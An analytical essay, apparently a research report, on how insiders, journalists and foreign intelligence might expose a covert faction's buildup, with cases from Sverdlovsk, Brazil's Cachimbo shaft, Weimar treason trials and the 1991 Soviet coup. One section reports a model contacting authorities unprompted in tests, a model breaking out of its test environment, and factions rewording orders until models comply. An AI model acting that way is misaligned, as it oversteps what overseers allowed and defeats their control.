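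Grimes also assumes that people leak independently of one another, and he kept that assumption in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. But colleagues hear the same threats and often share the same beliefs. If 30,000 people share a secret for 16 years, the chance of exposure is 84 percent on the low estimate of p. If there is instead an even chance that fear or loyalty silences all of them, and an even chance that each is twice as likely to talk as Grimes estimated, the average p is the same but the chance of exposure falls to 48 percent.

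A state that punishes leakers can lower p for everyone. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that American intelligence staff are learning to stay silent because of a campaign of firings and clearance revocations. Nobody has measured the effect, but it could be large. If fear cut p to a tenth of the low estimate, the 84 percent would fall to 18 percent.

Finally, Grimes assumes that a single leak ends the secret, but Hagen gives several counterexamples. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, said in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney also came forward, but little changed until Snowden did so with documents. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded in 1972, and a group that included another health service employee sent an editorial about it to two leading newspapers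 without result. L is therefore closer to the chance that somebody talks than to the chance that anybody acts on the disclosure.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union ran one of the largest illegal weapons programmes in history, which makes it a useful test of the formula. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The treaty took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. Soviet leaders were expanding their programme at the time, and in 1973 they ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made drugs and vaccines. Ken Alibek, later its deputy head, put Biopreparat's staff at more than 30,000 and the whole programme's at about 60,000.

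In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. He was the first senior scientist to leave the programme and describe it to a Western government. For 30,000 people, the formula gives an 84 percent chance of exposure between 1973 and 1989.

The fit is weaker than it looks, because the formula also gives an even chance of exposure by 1979 and, if all 60,000 people knew, a 97 percent chance by 1989. The secret therefore lasted longer than expected from the formula. Soviet citizens had good reason to fear the KGB, the state security service, and could rarely travel abroad, so p may have been unusually low.

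N may also have been lower, because many employees could believe that their work was medical or defensive. The Soviet Union did have an anthrax vaccine, which it licensed for wide use in people in 1953, as *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* recounts. If only 3,000 people understood what the programme was for, the chance of exposure by 1989 would have been about 18 percent. We can't tell from a single case which of these explanations is right.

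Pasechnik's defection did not make the programme public either. British and American officials raised it with Moscow privately, and Russia's government first admitted to it in 1992.

### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

An accident could have exposed the programme ten years before Pasechnik did. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military research site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Someone had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Soviet reports counted 96 cases and 66 deaths, but witnesses put the deaths at about 105. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes it as the only well-documented accident in a state biological weapons programme since the convention took effect.

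Soviet health authorities blamed contaminated meat. Local health workers inspected meat, warned people not to buy it from private sellers and vaccinated residents. This real public health work made the false explanation more believable, and some of the workers probably believed it themselves. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

The official account persuaded some Western scientists, most prominently Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for a ban on biological weapons. In 1988 a Soviet delegation that included Pyotr Burgasov, a former deputy health minister, told scientists in the United States that infected meat had caused the outbreak. Meselson called this plausible, which was reasonable because livestock in the region did catch anthrax and people can get it from infected meat. American officials suspected a military accident, but they could not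 show where the victims had been when they fell ill.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city to check. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden notes and tissue samples from 42 autopsies, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson's team interviewed survivors and relatives to find out where the victims had lived and worked. Most victims had spent their days in a narrow strip running south from Compound 19, and livestock had died of anthrax farther along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April 1979. Contaminated meat would not have caused cases along the wind's path, and the team concluded in *Science* in 1994 that the military site had released the spores. Decades later, scientists sequenced the bacterium's genome from the pathologists' specimens for *A Bacillus anthracis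 Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*.

The false account lasted so long because foreign scientists had to rely on Soviet health officials for their evidence. It was eventually disproved because two people outside the weapons programme had kept proof, and because the accident killed neighbours whose families remembered where they had been. An automated weapons plant would have fewer workers who could talk, but a fire at the plant or a drone crash on a farm could still expose it.

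### Where an insider can take a complaint

Suppose a technician learns that a batch of drones takes commands from the wrong office, and suspects that the faction controls the inspector general. The technician has four main alternatives.

| Recipient | What the recipient can do | How a faction could respond |
|---|---|---|
| A legislator | Demand documents, hold hearings, question ministers in public | Withhold classified files, or warn its allies on the committee |
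| A court | Order officials to hand over evidence or reinstate the technician | Claim that a trial would reveal state secrets |
| A journalist | Inform the public and every other watchdog at once | Prosecute the source, and in some countries the journalist |
| Another country | Offer protection and check the claim with its own intelligence | Call the technician a traitor and the claim foreign propaganda |

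An opposition legislator with a security clearance is often the best of these, since the faction cannot dismiss him and he can lawfully see the evidence. But he may not act on it. Hagen recounts that Drake alerted Congress about the NSA and turned to a newspaper reporter only after official channels failed. The government then prosecuted him.

Even a court case can depend on an agency the faction controls. In the United States, a person who knows of fraud against the government can sue the contractor on the government's behalf. The lawsuit is sealed at first, but the plaintiff must give the Justice Department a copy and the main evidence, and the department can ask the judge to dismiss the case. If the faction controls the Justice Department, it would learn what the plaintiff knows.

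Insiders usually go to another country only as a last resort. Pasechnik was safe from Soviet prosecution in Britain, but he had to leave his country, and the British government decided what to do with his information.

Insiders often talk after they have left or fallen out with their employer, like the embittered former director who told a journalist about Captain Lohmann's film company. An investigator can therefore learn a lot from resignations, dismissals and early retirements.

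### US law for intelligence staff

Staff of the intelligence agencies, which the main federal whistleblower law does not cover, have a separate route under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. An employee takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee can approach the committees directly. The original act required the employee to notify the agency head first and follow his instructions on how to contact the committees securely.

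A 2014 law forbids reprisals against intelligence staff for lawful disclosures to inspectors general, agency heads or the intelligence committees. It leaves enforcement to the president, a serious weakness when the president is the suspect. It also does not protect anyone who gives classified information to the press.

A complaint in August 2019 showed how much this route depends on one official. An intelligence officer reported that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence consulted the Justice Department and did not forward the complaint within the required seven days. Atkinson then told the committees that it existed, and they received it about two weeks later. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. If Atkinson had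 been more cautious, or had belonged to a faction like the one considered here, the committees might never have known to ask for the complaint.

Some staff may not know they have these rights. In August 2026 an inspector general found that the NSA's non-disclosure agreements lacked provisions on whistleblower rights (Wagner 2026, *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions*). The administration was then considering a standard agreement for the whole government. An employee who reads only the agreement could easily conclude that telling a congressional committee is a crime.

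### US law for AI company staff

Employees of an AI company could be among the first to notice a faction's plans, for example if an official asked them for a military model that would obey him even when his orders were illegal. As of August 2026, no federal law specifically protected these employees, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Most protections for private employees cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing, and the official's request might look like an ordinary defence contract.

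Companies can also give insiders a financial reason to stay silent. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

One of several proposals before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), went to a Senate committee in May 2025. According to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), it would protect current and former employees who report violations of law or failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Protecting the second kind of report would help someone who sees a danger but cannot say which law it breaks. In June 2026 Coons and Chuck Grassley proposed a nearly identical text as an amendment to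 the annual defence bill and extended it to contractors.

The amendment's prospects were uncertain in September. POGO, which campaigns for government accountability, reported that the House had passed its version of the defence bill but that a vote to bring the Senate's version to the floor had failed, 50 to 46. The Senate could still negotiate with the House using its committee's text, and senators might then never vote on floor amendments.

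State laws protect whistleblowers unevenly. Sayidali and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 protects safety disclosures only if the risk is "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A small guard of drones could seize a presidential palace without killing nearly that many people. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had also narrowed which employees qualify.

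By September 2026, New York was asking AI company employees to report possible breaches of state law, according to *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out* (Clark, 2026). State officials do not answer to the president, so they could offer an independent way to report federal officials, although they would have trouble obtaining classified evidence.

Employees may still doubt that any of this would save their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI defended dismissing safety researchers over an alleged breach of trust, while the researchers said the dismissals would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). Twenty House Democrats then sent a letter asking the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*,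 2026). Such a letter can embarrass a company, but it doesn't give a dismissed employee grounds to sue.

### Whether AI systems could refuse or report

Past seizures of power needed the cooperation of many people, and in South Korea in 2024 some soldiers held back. If AI systems replace people who might have objected, their developers could try to build in some of the same resistance. Forethought recommends rules that AI systems follow the law and do not assist coups. For the same reason, the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asked them to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power.

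Reporting is more contentious. In May 2025 Anthropic described tests in which Claude Opus 4 had evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to email and other tools, and instructions to take initiative. In some, it tried to alert the authorities or the press without being asked. The tests showed that a model could act as a whistleblower, but only in artificial conditions that encouraged bold action. In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic told Claude to rule out unauthorised reporting for the time being because Claude's judgement was not yet good enough.

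False alarms are one reason for that caution. Suppose, for illustration, that a government's AI systems handle 10 million tasks a year and wrongly report one in 100,000. Investigators would receive 100 false reports a year, and perhaps one accurate report of a real faction. Someone could also feed a model forged documents to make it accuse an innocent general. A government might be wary, too, of any system that can contact outsiders on its own. Sayidali and colleagues describe how an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

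A refusal is safer than a report because a mistaken refusal only stops the work. But a faction could get around refusals by dividing the project into harmless-looking tasks, or by training an AI model with public weights to stop refusing. It could also write conflicting instructions. Forethought gives the example of military robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. In some situations, these robots would carry out illegal orders.

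AI systems are also more likely than people to fail together, because copies of one model tend to react to the same order in the same way. A thousand copies are therefore not equivalent to a thousand potential witnesses. A faction could privately test different wordings of an order, thousands of times if necessary, until it found one that the model obeyed. By contrast, a colonel who sounded out even ten officers about a coup would risk one of them reporting him.

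Forethought's proposal to buy military AI from several providers would make it harder for a faction to word its requests so that the models comply, since wording that works on one company's model may fail on another's. The engineers who adapt the models would also remain potential witnesses. If a model refuses, the faction needs someone to retrain or replace it, and that person will know what it refused to do.

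## What journalists can find and what stops them publishing

Journalists can publish an insider's story even if the faction has suppressed the complaint. But they can't order officials to hand over documents, and the faction may be able to prosecute the journalists, search their homes or frighten their employers.

Reporters can discover a great deal about a secret military project, as they did in Brazil in the 1980s, but a state can use its courts against those who publish, as Germany did between the wars. The officers in these two cases were not hiding weapons to seize power at home.

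### Brazil's parallel nuclear programme

The armed forces ruled Brazil from 1964 to 1985. In 1975 their government agreed to buy nuclear power plants and fuel technology from West Germany, under international inspection. The military also ran a second, uninspected programme, which Brazilians came to call the parallel programme. *A Brief History of the Brazilian Nuclear Program* (Cirincione, 2004) describes how each service tried a different way of making material usable in a bomb. The navy enriched uranium in centrifuges, the army chose reactors suited to producing plutonium, and the air force experimented with lasers. Only the navy succeeded. It also wanted a nuclear-powered submarine, so its work had a plausible purpose other than a bomb.

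Brazilian physicists worked out part of this themselves. In 1982 the national physics society warned that separate research at an air force centre and a São Paulo institute could lead to a bomb if someone connected it. The centre's director replied that its work was strictly civilian. By 1984 several well-known physicists were telling newspapers that a military programme definitely existed. They were right, but they had inferred it from the kind of research under way, and officials could simply deny it.

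### How Folha de S.Paulo learned of the shaft

The evidence came from Arno Bertoldo, a geologist and former president of a geologists' association in Rio de Janeiro. Luiz Pinguelli Rosa, one of the critical physicists, later recalled Bertoldo telling him that the state mineral survey company, CPRM, was drilling in the Serra do Cachimbo, a remote range in the Amazon, and that its staff did not know why, since the area had no minerals of interest. Rosa advised Bertoldo to go to the press to force the government to respond.

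The resulting story, Folha de S.Paulo's *Serra Do Cachimbo May Be Nuclear Test Site* (1986), appeared on 8 August. The São Paulo daily reported that the armed forces had just finished a shaft 320 metres deep and one metre wide on a military reservation at Serra do Cachimbo, and that the site could be used for several kinds of nuclear test or for storing nuclear waste.

A reporter would probably never have seen a hole one metre across inside a closed military area. But the armed forces could not dig it alone. They relied on CPRM, which belonged to the Ministry of Mines and Energy and whose geologists had been surveying the rock and groundwater since 1981. CPRM had three presidents while it worked on the project. The shaft took a year to drill and line, with up to 40 people working on it at times. CPRM lacked the technology for such a wide hole, so the air force's technical centre imported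 a drilling column from the United States.

The project had a code name, its participants knew it was secret, and only CPRM's directors received progress reports. But the secrecy had a weakness, because geologists could tell the job made no sense. Reporters looking for an AI-directed force could therefore start with specialists whose work has no obvious purpose, such as an electrician who has wired charging points for thousands of drones at a depot that officially stores tents.

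### Denial, money and a public burial

Folha told the government about the story the night before it ran. President José Sarney, the first civilian to hold the office since 1964, replied through his press secretary: "No document of this kind has ever come to my desk." The general who headed his military staff called the information "absolutely untrue".

The physics society then set up a commission to study the shaft. Its members concluded that the dimensions and the local geology ruled out storing waste there, and that the shaft closely resembled the ones the United States used for nuclear weapons tests in Nevada. They also found that Brazil could not yet produce enough material for a bomb. The society sent the study to Sarney and, when officials disputed it, released it to newspapers, which printed it in full. A second commission, from Brazil's main scientific association, was more cautious,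 finding that conditions at the site were necessary for a weapons test but not sufficient.

In 1987 the journalist Tania Malheiros revealed in Folha that the military had been financing its nuclear programme through secret "Delta" bank accounts. Nuclear Monitor's *Does Brazil have the Bomb?* (1994), a review of her later book, credits this discovery with triggering an official congressional investigation. Legislators could do more with bank accounts, which have records and signatories, than with a hole on an air force base. At a joint congressional inquiry in 1990, the physicist Ennio Candotti raised the possibility that scientists had worked on a military programme without knowing it, because the work was so compartmentalised.

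Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, closed the site in September 1990. He flew officials and photographers to Cachimbo and threw lime into the shaft as the heads of the three armed services watched. A week later he told the United Nations that Brazil rejected all nuclear explosions, even for peaceful purposes. The parallel programme also lost its privileged funding, according to *Brazil's Nuclear History* from the Arms Control Association.

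Sarney admitted in August 2005 that he had misled the public. In a television interview covered in MercoPress' *Brazilian military had plans to build atomic bomb* (2005), he said that the National Security Council had told him about the test site in 1986, about a year after he took office. He had ordered the council's head to seal the shaft at once and announce that it was for nuclear waste. He hid the truth because Brazil was trying to improve relations with Argentina, which might have concluded that the two countries were in a nuclear race. His 1986 denial may have been literally true, since he had only denied seeing a document.

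If the armed forces had sealed the shaft in 1986, as Sarney said he ordered, Collor would have had nothing to fill in four years later. Either they ignored the order, they carried it out badly, or Sarney misremembered. The newspaper story was not enough to close the site, and apparently neither was a president's private order.

### What the reporting had and had not established

Mark Hibbs, a nuclear analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, questioned the usual version of events in Arms Control Wonk's *Looking Back at Brazil's Boreholes* (2014). Unnamed Brazilians who had been in or around the nuclear programme told him the shafts were useless for testing. Collor's inspectors had found water at the bottom and no cabling, and the holes were not vertical. One former official called them "in effect, a hoax". In his account, officers had drilled them to show progress and so win money for a project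 on peaceful nuclear explosions, which some countries then hoped to use for digging canals. Collor saw a chance to weaken the military and impress foreign governments.

This account is plausible but unproven. People connected with the programme have a reason to play it down. The missing cables prove little, because Folha had reported that the test area would not be ready until 1991. Water could have collected while the shaft stood unused for four years, and a geologist quoted in the original story had warned that the rock was porous. The crooked drilling is better evidence for the account. Even if the account is true, officers who wanted to deceive the president about their progress would also have been a problem for civilian control, though a smaller one than officers who had a bomb.

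*The Brazilian Navy's atomic bomb ambition* (MercoPress, 2005) quotes a much stronger claim from José Luiz Santana, who ran the national nuclear commission under Collor. He said his team had found uranium, a detonator and a sphere to hold the explosive. The commission replied that it had nothing in its archives to support this. Another of Collor's officials recalled that the new government had stopped a military intelligence van as it left the presidential offices full of papers, some with clues to a bomb project. If other vans got away with papers, that could explain why the commission has no record of the find.

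| Claim made in 1986 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| The military had dug a 320-metre shaft at Cachimbo | Collor showed it to photographers, and Sarney admitted it |
| The shaft was for nuclear tests | Sarney agreed in 2005, but Hibbs's sources say officers dug it to win funding |
| It might be for nuclear waste | The physics society and Hibbs's sources both considered it unsuitable |
| Work on a warhead was under way | Santana described bomb parts, but no public record confirms them |
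| No document about it had reached Sarney | Sarney later said that his own security council had told him in 1986 |

Reporters can often prove that something exists well before anyone can prove its purpose. Folha was right about the object, its location and the people who built it, but its claim about the warhead remains unproven. In September 1986, a month after the story, American analysts saw no "political decision" to build a weapon, according to the archive summary of the CIA's *President Sarney and Brazil's Nuclear Policy* (1986). Cirincione also concludes that Brazil had no programme dedicated to producing weapons, only a consensus on acquiring the ability to build them and a "narrow faction" that wanted a bomb. The journalist who exposed Captain Lohmann's secret fund in 1927 was right about the money but wrong about its purpose.

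### Treason trials in Weimar Germany

Sarney's government denied Folha's report. In Germany between 1922 and 1931, journalists who reported on the army's illegal rearmament could face trial for treason, even though the Treaty of Versailles had banned the weapons they described. Tscheu examines four of these trials.

Prosecutors relied on two laws from before the First World War. Section 92 of the criminal code punished anyone who published news that had to stay secret from other governments for the "good of the Reich", and the Espionage Act of 1914 covered military secrets. Defendants argued that they had exposed a breach of a treaty Germany had signed. The supreme court, the Reichsgericht, answered that the treaty bound states, not their citizens, and that exposing unlawful conditions could still harm the country.

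No law defined the "good of the Reich". Since 1884 the court had treated it as a question of fact that depended on the political situation, and in practice it asked government experts. The Foreign Office advised on the harm to foreign relations, and the defence ministry on whether the story was true. A faction that controlled both ministries would therefore have supplied the main evidence against the journalists who exposed it.

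Journalists could be convicted whether or not their reports were true. In 1923 a court sentenced Walter Oehme to a year in prison for reports on paramilitary recruitment and a secret meeting about a border force. It declared the reports untrue, but ruled that this affected only the sentence.

Berthold Jacob and Friedrich Küster stood trial in 1928 over articles about a ferry accident in which eighty soldiers drowned during an army exercise. Jacob had written that many of the dead were temporary volunteers, whom Germany was not allowed to recruit. The judges found this false, and prosecution files suggest that he had relied mostly on hearsay. The judges convicted both men anyway, because even a false story could give Germany's former enemies material for accusations.

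The judges also criticised Jacob and Küster for going to the public before the authorities. The two men's lawyers replied that the defence ministry never responded to such reports, and the defence minister, Wilhelm Groener, confirmed that this had been a problem under his predecessor. The court considered the point irrelevant because neither man had tried going to the authorities. Journalists investigating a faction could face the same demand, and meeting it would warn the suspects before publication.

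### The trial of Carl von Ossietzky

On 12 March 1929 the left-wing magazine Die Weltbühne published an article by Walter Kreiser on German aviation. Kreiser wrote that a coastal flying department of the airline Lufthansa was a disguised navy unit. The army had a similar unit at a Berlin airfield. After a member of parliament asked about it, the unit moved to the other side of the field and took a new name. Each unit had about thirty to forty aircraft, and not all of them were always in Germany.

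Prosecutors charged Kreiser and the magazine's editor, Carl von Ossietzky. The Foreign Office delayed the case because it feared bad publicity before a disarmament conference, but the court convicted both men in November 1931 and sentenced them to eighteen months in prison. According to a review by Germany's present Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (1992), the trial court knew the article was substantially true because military experts had sworn that the units were camouflaged. The trial court held that foreign armies could use the details and that citizens who wanted the law enforced had to go to the responsible German authorities.

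Some of the facts had already appeared in the minutes of a parliamentary committee, but the court replied that the article also contained secrets that the minutes did not. The satirist Kurt Tucholsky insisted in *Für Carl v. Ossietzky* that nobody had betrayed anything because the French already knew. What the French knew was still difficult to prove sixty years later, when Ossietzky's daughter asked for a retrial. Her historians could not get access to the French files, and the only relevant French intelligence report they could cite was dated six days after the article. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) refused the retrial in 1992, explaining that new facts could reopen the case but even a serious misreading of the law could not.

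The conviction also drew more attention to the rearmament. The New York Evening Post observed that the court had in effect confirmed the story. Kreiser fled to France before his sentence began, and there he published accounts of the secret trial. Ossietzky stayed and went to prison in May 1932. An amnesty freed him that December.

Carl von Ossietzky was free for only a couple of months. After the Nazis took power in 1933, the secret police arrested him, tortured him and sent him to a concentration camp, and the government banned *Die Weltbühne*, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Carl von Ossietzky as Prisoner in a Concentration Camp*. He received the Nobel Peace Prize while in custody and died in 1938 from the effects of his imprisonment.

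### Whether the trials silenced anyone

The Reichsgericht convicted journalists of treason in only eleven cases, most involving writers with Communist ties. Critics at the time claimed more than 600 convictions in a single year. The chief prosecutor, Ludwig Ebermayer, answered that 600 was the number of pending cases, which included military espionage, and that only four had ended in conviction. His office had to open an investigation whenever someone filed a complaint.

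The law also allowed harsher sentences than the courts imposed. Journalists received eighteen months on average, usually in a fortress, where conditions were better than in an ordinary prison and they could keep writing. Parliament repeatedly passed amnesties, one of which spared Jacob and Küster from serving any time.

Many cases never reached court because the Foreign Office asked prosecutors to drop them. Ebermayer had explained why in 1922, arguing that prosecuting a journalist over a hidden arms depot did more damage than the article, since it suggested that the government wanted to hide the weapons. Tscheu concludes that the court mostly followed the foreign policy of elected governments, and disputes the older view that these trials show a judiciary uniformly hostile to the republic.

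She also thinks the convictions generally did not deter journalists for long. Jacob wrote before his trial that he was unconcerned, and he signed a publishing contract while in custody. But he was a committed pacifist. A reporter on an ordinary newspaper, with an employer to worry about, might have dropped the subject after the first letter from a prosecutor. Court records don't include stories that were never written, so the eleven convictions are a poor measure of how much the public failed to learn.

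The leniency also depended on who was in office. The law had not changed, but the Foreign Office lost influence after Gustav Stresemann, its long-serving minister, died in 1929, and it could not stop the Ossietzky trial. Journalists in a country that rarely enforces its secrecy laws should ask which officials are restraining the prosecutors, and whether a faction could replace those officials.

### Pressure on reporters now

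A modern faction would have several ways to stop a story, most of them legal in many countries.

| Method | How a faction could use it | What can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution under secrecy laws | Charge the source or the journalist without disputing the facts | A public trial can confirm the story |
| Seizure of phones and notes | Identify every source a reporter has | A judge who limits the search, and copies kept abroad |
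| Loss of access | Bar critical reporters from buildings and briefings | Good sources rarely speak at briefings |
| Pressure on owners | Threaten licences, contracts or mergers | Owners with no other business before the government |
| Surveillance of sources | Match leaked files to the people who opened them | Information that many people hold |

A recent American case involved both a secrecy prosecution and the seizure of a reporter's devices. On 14 January 2026, FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter who covered the federal workforce, and took her phone and computers. Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Pentagon had requested the search because Natanson was obtaining and reporting classified information leaked by a contractor. The contractor was already in custody, and investigators told Natanson she was not the target. She had written a few weeks earlier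 that more than a thousand government employees had contacted her, so a search over one man's alleged leak could frighten hundreds of people who had nothing to do with it. Governments have to protect some secrets, and nothing suggests that a faction ordered this search.

The Pentagon has also restricted access. In October 2025 most major American news organisations handed in their Pentagon passes rather than accept new rules under which reporters could lose access for soliciting information that officials had not approved for release. The department said the rules protected national security, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called access a privilege. The New York Times challenged the rules in court that December. Reporters can still telephone sources, but they are less likely to meet a worried officer by chance in the building.

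Public support can still lead prosecutors to drop a case. In 2015 German prosecutors investigated the blog Netzpolitik.org for treason after it published the domestic intelligence service's plans for internet surveillance. The World Socialist Web Site's *German court in 1992 upheld 1931 treason conviction of Carl von Ossietzky* (2015) describes a wave of anger at the case and comparisons with Ossietzky. Prosecutors dropped it that August. A faction that already controlled the streets might care less about protests.

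Owners can be easier to influence than reporters. Peru's intelligence chief bribed the owners of most of the country's television news channels, but he had to supervise the channels constantly. An owner who wants a government contract may cancel an investigation without being asked.

Surveillance is harder for an outsider to notice. In 1980 a security office in Brazil's Ministry of Mines and Energy listed physicists, industrialists, senators and news outlets as part of a supposed conspiracy against the nuclear programme. The national intelligence service kept watching journalists after civilian rule returned. Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian political news site, describes a 1987 intelligence report that gave advance notice of a story in the newspaper Jornal do Brasil. Sarney's former spokesman, who had also passed on the president's denial about Cachimbo, said that Sarney had never received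 such reports or known that anyone wrote them.

AI would make this kind of surveillance take much less work. Software could compare millions of access logs, phone records and door passes with the details in a published story and produce a short list of suspected sources within minutes. A faction could also use AI to forge convincing documents, send them to reporters, and then expose the forgeries to discredit the genuine documents. Reporters can use similar tools to search leaked files, but the tools don't make frightened sources more willing to talk.

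### When the press can replace a captured watchdog

The successful investigations share a few conditions, including a source outside the faction's chain of command. Bertoldo did not work for the air force, so the officers who ran the project had no direct power over his career.

The story also needs a publisher that the faction cannot close or buy. Folha was privately owned, and the generals had given up the presidency the year before. The first account of Washington's secret missile sales to Iran appeared in a Lebanese magazine, which American officials could not prosecute under their secrecy laws. Kreiser could write about his trial only because he had reached France. An investigator who expects trouble could give the same evidence to newspapers in two or three countries, so that suppressing one would achieve little.

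Finally, the story needs a physical fact that others can check. Brazilian physicists had spent two years accusing the military of running a secret programme before Folha reported the shaft. The shaft's depth, width and location let other scientists test the official explanation and show that it was wrong. Jacob's claim about the drowned soldiers could also have been checked, but he had not done enough checking himself, so the court could dismiss it. For an AI-directed force, such a fact might be the serial number on a crashed drone or the address of a warehouse.

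These conditions come from cases that became public, so they may be less reliable than they look. Nobody knows how many reporters had a good source and a brave editor and still failed. Publication also doesn't force anyone to act. Cachimbo stayed open for four years after Folha described it, until Brazil had a president who wanted to embarrass the military.

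## What foreign intelligence services can see and whom they tell

A faction that can prosecute journalists at home cannot do the same to a foreign intelligence service. Foreign services can also pay informants, intercept communications and photograph bases from space. But they work for their own governments, which decide whether to share what they find.

A foreign service can help expose a covert buildup only if four conditions hold:

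1. It is watching the right people or places.
2. It recognises what it sees as a faction's work and not ordinary state business.
3. Its government wants to reveal the finding.
4. It can reach someone who is able to believe the warning and act on it.

The warning fails if any one of these four conditions fails. If each had, for illustration, a 70 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones did, all four would hold about 24 percent of the time. American intelligence agencies dealt with secret activity inside the Soviet Union, Taiwan and Peru, with very different results.

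### The plot against Gorbachev

In August 1991 the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, was about to sign a Union Treaty that would transfer most of the central government's authority to the republics. On 19 August, the day before the signing, a self-appointed committee announced that he was ill and that it was taking power. Savranskaya (2011), in *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later*, identifies its leaders as Vladimir Kryuchkov, the chairman of the KGB, and Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister. They held Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. Demonstrators surrounded the tanks outside the Russian parliament, key army units disobeyed orders, and the coup collapsed within three days.

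The KGB should have warned Gorbachev about the 1991 coup attempt, but its chairman was leading the plot. Gorbachev's warning came from Washington instead, two months before the attempt. In Carnegie Council's *Ambassador Jack Matlock on the 1991 Soviet Coup Attempt* (2011), Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in 1991, described how it reached Gorbachev.

On 20 June Gavriil Popov, the mayor of Moscow, called on Matlock at his residence. Both men assumed that the KGB had bugged the room, so they chatted about city politics while Popov wrote on a slip of paper that a coup against Gorbachev was being organised and could come at any time. He wanted the Americans to tell Boris Yeltsin, the newly elected president of Russia, who was in Washington, because he could not safely telephone Yeltsin himself. Matlock wrote back to ask who was behind it. Popov wrote down the surnames of Kryuchkov, Yazov,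 the prime minister Valentin Pavlov and the chairman of parliament, Anatoly Lukyanov. Then he tore up the paper and put the pieces in his pocket.

In Washington, Yeltsin read the message and said the Americans had better warn Gorbachev. Matlock went to see Gorbachev that evening but left out the names. The United States couldn't confirm them, and he thought an American ambassador who accused the heads of the Soviet security service, army, government and parliament would seem to be staging an outrageous provocation. Gorbachev laughed and said something to his aide about naïve Americans. Then he turned serious, thanked Matlock and said he had things well in hand.

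President George H. W. Bush telephoned Gorbachev the next day, 21 June, and they spoke for about 40 minutes (Fitzwater, 1991, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Telephone Conversation*). During the call, Bush let slip that the information had come from Popov. The KGB maintained the line, so Kryuchkov almost certainly learned who had informed on him. Popov found out about the disclosure a few weeks later, when Gorbachev wagged a finger at him at a reception and asked why he was telling the Americans fairy tales.

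Popov had found an independent way to send information out of Moscow, through a foreign embassy and its encrypted link to Washington. This protected him until Bush used a telephone line that the chief suspect controlled.

### What came from the mayor and what came from US intelligence

The specific information in the warning came from Popov, as Gorbachev himself said twenty years later, according to AFP's *Gorbachev says Bush warned him of 1991 coup* (2011). But when Gorbachev disclosed the warning in November 1991, the Los Angeles Times editorial *Don’t Worry, Everything’s Fine* treated it as a tribute to US intelligence, and the White House spokesman said officials had possessed "some fairly specific information" about the plot. Matlock had chosen his words to avoid suggesting an intelligence report, telling Gorbachev that the news was more than a rumour but unconfirmed. Gorbachev's aide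 Anatoly Chernyaev still recorded it as an intelligence report.

The editorial adds that Secretary of State James Baker gave his Soviet counterpart a similar warning. Baker's information may well have also come from Popov, in which case the Soviet government received two warnings from a single source.

US intelligence agencies understood well why a coup was likely and roughly when it would happen. Berkowitz and Richelson, in *The CIA Vindicated*, describe the agency's papers from that spring and the president's briefing just before the coup. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Experts Saw Coup--and Its Failure--Coming* (1991) describes another warning a week before the coup.

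| Date in 1991 | What US officials learned | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April | Hardliners were talking of using the army to restore order, reform-minded officers had lost important posts, and the security forces had shown they could move many troops into Moscow quickly | CIA analysts |
| May | Power would shift to the republics within a year unless a "traditionalist coup" prevented it | CIA analysts |
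| 20 June | Four named officials were organising a coup | Popov |
| About 12 August | There was "a real possibility" that hardliners would act to stop the Union Treaty | US intelligence officials |
| 17 August | A former Gorbachev adviser, Alexander Yakovlev, had warned of a planned "party and state coup" | The president's daily intelligence brief |

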